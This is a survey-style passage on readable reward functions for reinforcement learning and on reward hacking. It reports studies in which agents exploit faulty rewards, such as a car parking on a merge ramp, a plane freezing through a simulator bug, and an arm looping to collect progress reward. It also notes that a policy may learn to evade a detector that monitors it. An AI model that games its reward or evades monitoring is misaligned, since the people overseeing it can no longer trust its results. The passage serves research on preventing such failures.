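Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with AIRL, the adversarial method that its fitness formula comes from, and with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a similar classifier and rewards the agent when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five training runs on four simulated robots.

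| Reward | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2,212 ± 54 | 2,675 ± 292 | 6,239 ± 237 | 6,455 ± 302 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2,143 ± 80 | 2,072 ± 576 | 5,707 ± 210 | 5,809 ± 106 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | 2,106 ± 76 | 2,229 ± 600 | 6,085 ± 804 | 5,921 ± 301 |
| GAIL, 10 demonstrations | 1,902 ± 183 | 790 ± 90 | 3,871 ± 408 | 4,772 ± 251 |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2,056 ± 92 | 1,982 ± 101 | 5,521 ± 674 | 6,521 ± 337 |
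| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2,028 ± 82 | 2,108 ± 293 | 4,308 ± 306 | 6,512 ± 291 |

On Humanoid, both neural methods did better than GRACE with 200 demonstrations, although Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks. The gap there between the best code reward and the best neural one is 600 points, about three times its standard error, while GRACE's leads on the other three robots are all less than twice theirs. GRACE's advantage is much clearer against GAIL with only 10 demonstrations.

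For the robots, the language model wrote a function that computed statistics for each numbered feature, such as its average and spread in expert and other runs. Sapora and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on Humanoid because the state is a very long list of numbers, which language models process poorly as text.

In the grid mazes, GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. GRACE had the higher success rate on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. However, GRACE's code read a grid listing the type and colour of the object in every cell, while GAIL's network worked from images of the maze. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of code from the benefit of named inputs.

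Agents trained on GRACE's code also beat agents trained on the true reward in 7 of the 20 mazes and did worse in 4. In one task, opening a door in a given location, the success rate rose from 39% to 100%. In these mazes, agents get the true reward only when they succeed, while GRACE's code can also reward progress. For the simulated robots, which usually get a true reward at every step, no code reward beat the true reward.

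### Steps in place of slopes

A tree can follow a slope only in steps. Suppose the true reward rises in a straight line with one feature, whose values are spread evenly over a range, and a tree divides the range into $k$ equal leaves. The variance left inside the leaves is $1/k^2$ of the total, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

With a single feature, ten leaves capture 99% of the variation, but the number of leaves needed multiplies when the reward adds up several features. If three independent features matter equally, a tree with 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 leaves can split two of them into three levels and the third into two, which gives an $R^2$ of 84%. A weighted sum represents the same reward exactly with three weights.

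The oracle for Follow is a sum of this kind:

$$R = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error})$$

The up error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward directions. Follow is also the task where the tree lost the most. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and neural networks shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but they say this needs further experiments.

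The formula for Land makes their explanation less convincing. Eleven of its 15 terms are linear and four are thresholds, yet the tree's median was only 0.036 below the neural model's. The tasks also differ in their starting positions and in how the other aircraft moves, so comparing three of them can't isolate the effect of linearity. Testing the explanation would require one task with several oracles that differ only in how many of their terms are thresholds.

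### Lost shaping

Flat leaves also make learning harder, even when the tree's rewards are roughly right. Suppose a tree's only distance threshold is at 73 units, and the agent is 150 units behind the other jet and can close at most 5 units per step. After ten steps it is still at least 100 units away, so every plan it considers stays in the same leaf, and distance gives it no basis for choosing the five best. The oracle for Chase gives one more point per step for each unit closer, so faster plans score higher. A split on closing speed would let the tree distinguish these plans, because the agent can change its speed within ten steps.

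Soft output is another remedy, but it makes the reward harder to read. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between shaped rewards, which perform well, and simple unshaped rewards, which people can trace. They suspected that hard output was too sparse, but the Breakout scores only partly support this. Hard output scored worse than soft output with the penalty and slightly better without it.

Readers can often accept a small amount of shaping. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) look for rewards that are non-zero in only a few states but still let an agent learn quickly. Suppose the arm has to carry the cup through 12 positions, and at first it moves forward or back at random, except at the starting position, where it can only move forward. It takes 144 steps on average to reach position 12, but a milestone at position 6 brings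 the first reward after an average of 36.

The milestone can also leave the best policy unchanged. In the potential-based form that Ng, Harada and Russell described, the potential would be 1 from position 6 until delivery and 0 elsewhere. With no discounting, the arm earns 1 when it crosses into position 6, loses 1 if it goes back, and earns 1 less on delivery. If delivery was worth 10, every completed run still totals 10, so the arm gains nothing by crossing the milestone repeatedly. A reader checks one threshold instead of a different bonus at every position.

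### Missing features

The 30 features for the jet tasks came from engineers with experience in aerospace simulation and included everything in the oracles' formulas. Missing features therefore can't explain why the trees performed worse than networks with the same 30 inputs.

The soft trees used for Atari had no named features. Each tree had three nodes, and each node could apply only one convolution to the screen before making its decision. Such a tree has no direct way to represent "the ball has just hit a brick", which depends on comparing several frames. The experiment changed both the model's size and its form, so the low scores may come from limited capacity rather than the tree structure. Testing a neural reward with as many parameters as the tree would help separate the two.

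### Better ranking, worse flying

On Follow and Land, the trees ordered more of the recorded comparisons correctly than the neural rewards, but agents using the tree rewards still had higher regret. Bewley and colleagues conclude that learning a good policy and reproducing the comparisons are different problems, a point they credit to Lindner and others.

Part of the tree's lead may come from how Bewley and colleagues measured it. They tested each reward on the comparisons collected during its own training, so the tree and neural rewards were tested on different flights. If the neural reward's agents flew well sooner, more of their flights would have been alike and harder to rank. Bewley and colleagues also tested all the models on the same sets of flights, by agents that used the oracle's formula with some random actions added. The trees had no general lead on these flights, and the neural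 rewards agreed with the oracle about as well as the better trees on some measures and slightly better on others.

A reward can also rank whole flights correctly but assign credit to the wrong steps, as equal credit did with the detour. Suppose a 20-step flight earns −10 at each of the first ten steps, while the jet is still turning, and 0 at each of the last ten. A reward of −5 at every step gives the same total of −100, so it ranks the flight correctly against others. But the agent plans only ten steps ahead, and with this reward it scores ten more steps of turning and ten steps of level flight at −50 each, when their true values are −100 and 0.

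The reward code GRACE produced for the mazes gave every expert state a higher value than every negative state. But on a new task, opening the door that matches a key's colour, agents trained on this code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

### Is a sacrifice necessary?

Rudin argues that people don't generally have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. When the data consist of meaningful, structured features and have been carefully prepared, she says, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. She adds that a readable model helps researchers find and fix problems in the data, which can make the next model more accurate.

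The jet tasks meet Rudin's condition, and the trees still did worse on all three. But a tree is only one readable form. A weighted sum could have represented the oracle exactly on Follow, and Bewley and colleagues did not test one. They also read the Chase tree only after the experiment ended. Nobody then added comparisons about the missing distance of 20, refitted the tree and measured the regret again, which is the kind of improvement Rudin has in mind. These results show that one way of fitting trees lowers performance, but leave open whether readability itself does.

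Image inputs are a more serious problem for readable rewards. Sapora and colleagues point out that code is badly suited to a goal such as "navigate to the cat", because it is hard to describe in code what a cat looks like. They also expect hand-coded rules to fail abruptly when an assumption breaks, while a neural network often gets worse gradually. The Atari results fit this view, although three-node trees are a weak test of what a readable model could do with images.

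Rudin's argument is also about prediction, whereas a reward has to help an agent learn. A reward that is right in every state can still leave an agent with nothing to learn from, as the sparse true reward did in some of the mazes. Even if Rudin is correct about accuracy, agents may perform worse if an interpretable reward loses shaping. In an earlier account of the jet experiments, Bewley and colleagues accept that practical applications may trade some performance for interpretability, and call for better algorithms to reduce the loss.

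### Larger models and false causes

Extra capacity also raises the risk of causal confusion, as Tien and others found. A model that can choose from more explanations is more likely to find one that fits by chance. Suppose a person answers ten comparisons, and an irrelevant feature differs at random between the two runs in each. The chance that it matches all ten answers, in one direction or the other, is 1 in 512. With 30 such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 6%. If a model can build 1,000 independent combinations of features, the chance rises to 86%.

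A small model can still have this problem, as the three-node Breakout tree showed. If a false cause accompanies the true one throughout the data, even the smallest model can rely on the false one. Limiting a model's capacity keeps it from fitting coincidences that need a complicated rule, but only new data can distinguish two simple rules that agree on all the existing data.

### Choosing a form

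The tests suggest a starting point for each form, though most of them cover only a few tasks.

| Form | Inputs | Data | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A short, complete list of named features | About ten questions, or a few demonstrations | A slope wherever a feature has one |
| Tree | Named features with unknown thresholds or combinations | Several hundred comparisons, collected while the agent trains | None inside a leaf, unless some features measure progress |
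| Soft tree | Named features, or simple images | About 2,000 comparisons in CartPole | Near thresholds, and only with soft output |
| Formula or program | Named measurements, or a structured description of the state | A few demonstrations, or an automatic test of success | Whatever the search adds, which then needs checking |
| Labelled sum | Goals that someone can already write separately | None for the split itself | As much as the parts provide |

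For a task with named features, an engineer can fit a weighted sum first, because it needs the least data and gives the agent a slope to follow. If the weighted sum keeps misranking the same kind of pair, a tree can show whether it is missing a threshold or a combination of features. The engineer can then add a missing threshold to the weighted sum as a feature, which keeps the slopes of the other terms. In Chase, this would give a smooth penalty for distance plus a fixed penalty below an altitude of 50, much like the oracle's formula.

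A labelled sum loses little performance when the designer already has a reward made of several terms, since MacGlashan and colleagues' decomposed agents scored about as well as ordinary ones after two corrections. A reward written as code is more attractive when someone has demonstrations and a structured state but no time to answer comparisons. It becomes less attractive as the state grows to hundreds of unnamed numbers.

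For images, Sapora and colleagues propose, but have not tested, reward code that would call trained image recognisers and apply readable rules to their outputs. A small neural network could handle any part that is too hard to program. A person could read the rules but would have to test the recognisers separately, much as with the taught features in FERL.

An engineer can also measure the performance loss on the actual task by having people compare runs from two agents, one trained on the readable reward and one on a neural reward, without knowing which is which. Unlike the oracle regret ratio, this doesn't require a known true reward, which real tasks lack. If the agents are equally good, 50 pairs of runs will produce a split of 30–20 or wider about one time in five, and a split of 35–15 or wider less than one time in a hundred.

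## Training a policy hard against a simple reward

If a reward has a fault, training an agent for longer or giving it a larger network can make its behaviour worse, because stronger optimisation is more likely to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. Researchers call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues consider the name unfair because the agent is correctly optimising a flawed reward.

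### Sacrificing what the reward omits

Suppose a person values two quantities, $x$ and $y$, that share a budget of 10. For the robot arm, they could be the time spent keeping clear of the laptop and keeping the cup level. The true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of either quantity adds less than the one before. The reward includes only $x$.

| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Reward | True value |
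|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Budget used up | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Further training | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| Reward at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the policy spends the unused part of the budget on $x$, which does no harm. Once the budget runs out, it can only increase $x$ by reducing $y$, and at (8, 2) a unit of $y$ is already worth twice as much as a unit of $x$. The reward keeps rising, so the training curve doesn't show the problem. The best split is (5, 5), with a true value of 4.47, but its reward is only 5.

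*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a general model in which a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, all the attributes compete for limited resources, and the reward covers only some of them. The robot increases its reward step by step until no further increase is possible. The paper proves that if this process settles on one state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one.

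The true value can end up higher than it started even when a missing attribute falls to its minimum. In the table, the final value of 3.16 is above the starting value because $y$ can't fall below 0. A second theorem covers the cases where the loss has no limit. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to meet the first requirement. Suppose each quantity $q$ contributes $-e^{-q}$ instead of $\sqrt{q}$, and $y$ can fall to −5. The true value then goes from −0.27 at (2, 2) to −0.14 at (8, 2), −1 at (10, 0) and −148 at (15, −5).

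The assumption that everything competes for resources matters most here. If the arm could hold the cup level without giving up any clearance, tilting the cup would earn no extra reward, so training would give the arm no incentive to spill. A designer therefore needs to identify the omitted features that the policy can preserve only by giving up reward. Adding those features to the reward removes the incentive to sacrifice them.

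### Staying just inside the better leaf

A policy can exploit a reward tree in a different way. If the cup tree splits at 20 cm, the arm earns as much for carrying the cup 20.1 cm from the laptop as for carrying it 40 cm away. If the tree also rewards fast delivery, the best route runs just outside the 20 cm boundary. A person who preferred runs with more clearance probably didn't mean that 20.1 cm was as good as 40 cm.

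Such a route is also fragile. If the policy learns it in a simulator with perfect positioning, and the real arm's position varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the cup will be within 20 cm about 42% of the time. A margin of 1.5 cm would reduce this to about 0.1%, but the tree does not reward the policy for keeping that margin. The Chase tree from the section on inspection would likewise not penalize a jet for flying anywhere inside its lowest distance threshold.

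Replacing a smooth reward with steps can also reverse which of two policies scores higher. Suppose the true reward is the distance in centimetres divided by 40, and the tree gives 1 beyond 20 cm and 0 otherwise. One policy always holds the cup at 21 cm. Another holds it at 19 cm half the time and at 40 cm the other half. The second policy has the higher average true reward, about 0.74 against 0.53, but the tree gives it an average of 0.5 and the first policy 1.

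| Policy | Tree's reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 21 cm | 1 | 0.53 |
| 19 cm or 40 cm, equally often | 0.5 | 0.74 |

### When is a simplified reward safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a similar example, with a step function in place of a bell-shaped curve, to introduce a formal definition. Two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

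$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policies' average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the simplified reward can never lower the true one.

Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If each room is truly worth 1, a reward that leaves out one room is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter less than any single detail that remains. Sparse weighted sums can break this condition. If an L1 penalty keeps one feature worth 1 and removes four worth 0.3 each, the removed features are worth 1.2 together, so the reward is hackable even though each removed weight was small.

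Hacking is harder to rule out beyond such small examples. For the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state. Suppose the true reward gives 1 per step in state A and 0.1 in state B, while the simplified one gives 1 per step in A and nothing in B. A change in behaviour that adds one step in A and removes 20 from B raises the simplified return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. The same limit applies to the set of policies that score nearly as well as possible and to the set of nearly deterministic ones. If the set of policies is finite, though, there is always an unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently from the true one without treating them all as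 equal.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also counts disagreements between the simplified and true rewards that may never matter. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They note that training is unlikely to find a policy with a low simplified score and a high true score, so such a policy is rarely a danger, and that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. The theorem applies to neural rewards as well as readable ones, unless the network ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

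*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and others, gives a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the simplified reward to correlate with the true one for that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the simplified reward earns less true reward than the base policy. In the square-root example, ending at (10, 0) is hacking if the base policy is (8, 2) but not if it is (2, 2), because (10, 0) earns 3.16 and (2, 2) earns only 2.83.

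### Bugs in reward code

A program can contain omissions and thresholds, and it can also contain plain mistakes. Suppose the arm starts 100 cm from the table and can move 10 cm per step. The code pays 0.1 points for each centimetre of progress and 5 points for delivery, which ends the run. To avoid penalising small corrections, the programmer writes the progress term as

$$0.1 \times \max(0,\; d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}})$$

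where $d$ is the distance to the table in centimetres. A direct delivery earns 15 points. An arm that moves 10 cm forward and 10 cm back for 100 steps earns 50. Even an untrained arm moves back and forth, so the learning algorithm starts reinforcing the mistake from the first run. Knox and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a common loophole, in which an agent circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal. Removing the maximum fixes it, since each step back then costs as much as the step forward earned. A programmer could find the bug without training by running the code on a path that returns to its starting point and checking that the progress terms add up to 0.

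Other bugs appear only under stronger optimisation. A policy benefits from Eureka's faulty spin penalty only after getting past the jump at the speed threshold, which a cautious or briefly trained policy may never do.

Methods that generate reward code therefore differ in how much they train a policy against a reward before an engineer uses it. Eureka trains a policy on each working candidate, so it can reject rewards that fail during that training but not those that would fail later. CARD, as Tayal and colleagues describe it, refines its code without training a policy at each round, which saves compute but gives up this screening. They write in their survey that generated code should compile, run and accurately reflect the original intention. Compiling and running are easy to check automatically, but exploitation happens when the code doesn't reflect the intention.

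Training a language model against a written checklist has similar weaknesses. Suppose a reward for summaries gives a point for each of five statements that a second model judges to be true, such as "names the main finding". This reward is a weighted sum that omits any feature not on the list, such as whether the summary's other claims are accurate. The model being trained can also earn a point when the judge wrongly accepts a statement as true. Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the text. The closest result on training is a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and others, in which optimising a learned reward too far produced summaries that people rated lower. Their reward was a neural network, so the result doesn't show how quickly a checklist would fail.

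### Stronger agents and worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more harm when trained on a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents on the true reward. Their main measure of optimisation pressure was the size of the policy's network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

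| Fault in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy reached a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour. On a road where cars join from a ramp, small policies slowed the other traffic slightly to merge, while larger ones stopped the controlled car on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 28 metres per second. If one car parks instead, the other 19 can drive at 30, and the reward, which is the average speed, rises to 28.5 even though the parked car's passengers never arrive.

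The table suggests that choosing the wrong measure is more dangerous than getting a weight slightly wrong, but nine cases are too few to settle this, and the researchers chose the faults themselves. The outcome also depends on the kind of optimization pressure. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. With longer training on such a reward, the true score and the training reward both rose at first, but the true score later fell.

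A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards didn't prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per policy, and it was positive in most cases, including ones where the true reward fell. It was lower for trained policies than for policies early in training, so testing a reward on early behaviour can make it look safer than it is.

A reward for Riverraid encouraged the agent to stay alive and shoot as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they collected the reward without flying. Because the exploit came from the simulator, an engineer could understand the reward fully and still miss it.

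### Rewards that people tuned by hand

Knox and colleagues looked for faults in other researchers' published rewards, rather than planting them as Pan and colleagues did. Of the 19 self-driving papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded particular driving habits as well as results. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In another, on a racing game, the designers reported that their cars didn't take the best line because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

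Some of the tests need only the reward function. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate the returns for nine rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score. For all nine they also calculated how often a car could crash before the reward would rather leave it parked. If $p$ is the success rate at which the two options are equally good, then

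$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and parking earns 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when the probability of success is $p = 1/3$, which means two crashes for every successful trip, or one crash per 10 km driven. To raise this break-even point to a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would score at least as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

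These figures describe the rewards better than they predict how the resulting cars will drive. A policy that can drive perfectly never has to choose between crashing and staying parked, so a low penalty for crashing does most harm when the policy is weak or the road is dangerous. This fault becomes less harmful as the policy becomes more capable, whereas omitting a feature becomes more harmful. Knox and colleagues note that designers might choose low penalties because a large one can teach an unskilled agent never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

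All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote a linear reward, trained an agent and adjusted the weights or features until the behaviour looked acceptable. This tests the reward at only one level of optimisation pressure. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than they trained the test agents, beyond the conditions in which they checked the reward.

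Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study. They found evidence that the rewards overfitted to the particular conditions of the design process. The experts also typically judged each state and action separately, although an agent maximises the total over a run. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per step for holding the cup above the table and 5 for setting it down, which ends the run. Each number looks sensible, because delivery is better than hovering, but an arm that hovers for ten steps earns 10 points, while one that sets the cup down immediately earns only 5.

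### More gaps, but easier to find

A short reward has to leave things out, and both the theory and Pan and colleagues' experiments show how a policy can exploit the omissions. Agents can hack neural rewards too. Pan and colleagues list earlier cases, including a Pong agent that kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. Nobody in these studies trained policies of increasing strength against a readable reward and a neural one fitted to the same data, so the evidence doesn't show which fails sooner.

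The case for readable rewards is that people can find gaps in them earlier. An engineer can compare the rewards for crashing and staying parked with a few lines of arithmetic, and can check a progress term on a closed loop the same way. Someone who sees "average speed" in the reward can object that commuters care about arriving. An engineer can also compare crashing with staying parked under a neural reward by scoring two recorded trips, but has to think of those trips without a list of reward terms as a guide.

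However, the published driving rewards were already readable, and their designers still missed the faults. Readability helped once Knox and colleagues had a set of questions to ask. Even then, predicting the parked car on the ramp requires understanding traffic as well as the reward, and the frozen plane shows that some exploits depend on the simulator. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

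### Restricting or updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model help. The first is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the reward omits. If $y$ has to stay at 2, the policy in the square-root example stops at (8, 2), with a value of 4.24, and every gain in reward is also a gain in value. But the designer would have to protect a long list of attributes without knowing which ones they are.

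The second is to update the reward as the situation changes. At (8, 2), the designer could switch the reward to $y$, and the true value would rise until the split reached (5, 5). The guarantee holds only if the robot never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a large amount of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$, so the only safe strategy is to switch it off at once.

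### Treating the reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others proposed inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the reward it receives as a clue to what the designer wants. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the scenes they had in mind:

$$P(\hat w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\hat w)}$$

Here $\hat w$ denotes the weights the designer wrote and $w$ the true ones. $\Phi(\hat w)$ denotes the feature totals that $\hat w$ produces in those scenes, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The robot infers a range of plausible true weights from $\hat w$.

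Suppose the designer tested the cup reward only on tables with a laptop and no phone, and left the weight on closeness to a phone at 0. That feature was 0 in every test scene, so its weight had no effect there, and the written 0 gives no information about the right weight. The robot might consider −0.5, 0 and 0.5 equally plausible. On a table with a phone, the direct route passes close to the phone for four steps, while a detour loses 0.3 points, so the direct route is better under the written reward. If the weight is −0.5, the worst plausible case, the direct route loses 2 points and the detour only 0.3, so a cautious robot takes the detour. A robot that averaged over the three weights would still take the direct route, because their average is 0.

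The method can handle a feature whose weight was never tested, but only if someone has defined that feature, so the robot still has to measure closeness to phones. A cautious robot will also avoid harmless objects that were missing from the test scenes. The evidence is limited too. According to Pan and colleagues, the 2017 experiments used a 10 by 10 grid in which a sensor gave an incorrect reading at test time, and the method reduced the resulting reward hacking.

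### Staying close to a trusted policy

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* suggests another defence, which is to keep the policy near the base policy. Suppose an engineer rescales the true and simplified rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the states that the base policy visits, and their correlation there is $r$. A short calculation then gives, for the average reward per step,

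$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r \times \text{simplified gain} \;-\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The gains are relative to the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits to each state differ from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 1 on the simplified reward and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.46. With the same correlation, a simplified gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 25, the bound is −0.38, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. $\chi^2$ grows very quickly when the policy often visits states that are rare under the base policy. For example, a policy that spends half its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.1% has a $\chi^2$ of about 249.

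This defence also limits improvement, since a policy that must behave much like the base policy can't become much better than it. The engineer has to estimate $r$ too, which requires some measurement of the true reward.

Pan and colleagues instead took a small trusted policy with acceptable behaviour and flagged other policies whose choices of action differed too much from it. They scored a detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

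| Faulty reward | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, too narrow | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong measure | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The test was also easier than real monitoring, because Pan and colleagues left out policies that were hard to classify. If an engineer adds the detector to the training objective, the policy may learn to evade it too.

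### Refitting on the policy's own runs

A fitted reward can be accurate on average and still badly wrong in the states the policy visits. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) calls this combination of low error and poor behaviour an error-regret mismatch, and attributes it mainly to changes in which states the agent visits as it trains. A low enough error does guarantee limited harm in the worst case, but a designer may not be able to achieve an error that low.

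Collecting new judgements on the trained policy's runs targets this shift directly. GRACE adds the policy's runs to its negative examples, and Bewley and Lecue's trees improved when the comparisons were spread over more of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is guaranteed to earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but not under Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

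Pan and colleagues observed sudden shifts in behaviour, so the engineer needs to collect another batch of comparisons, including runs from the newest version, whenever the policy gets larger or trains for longer. Comparisons collected while a small policy still merges contain no parked cars, so a reward refitted to them will still favour parking.
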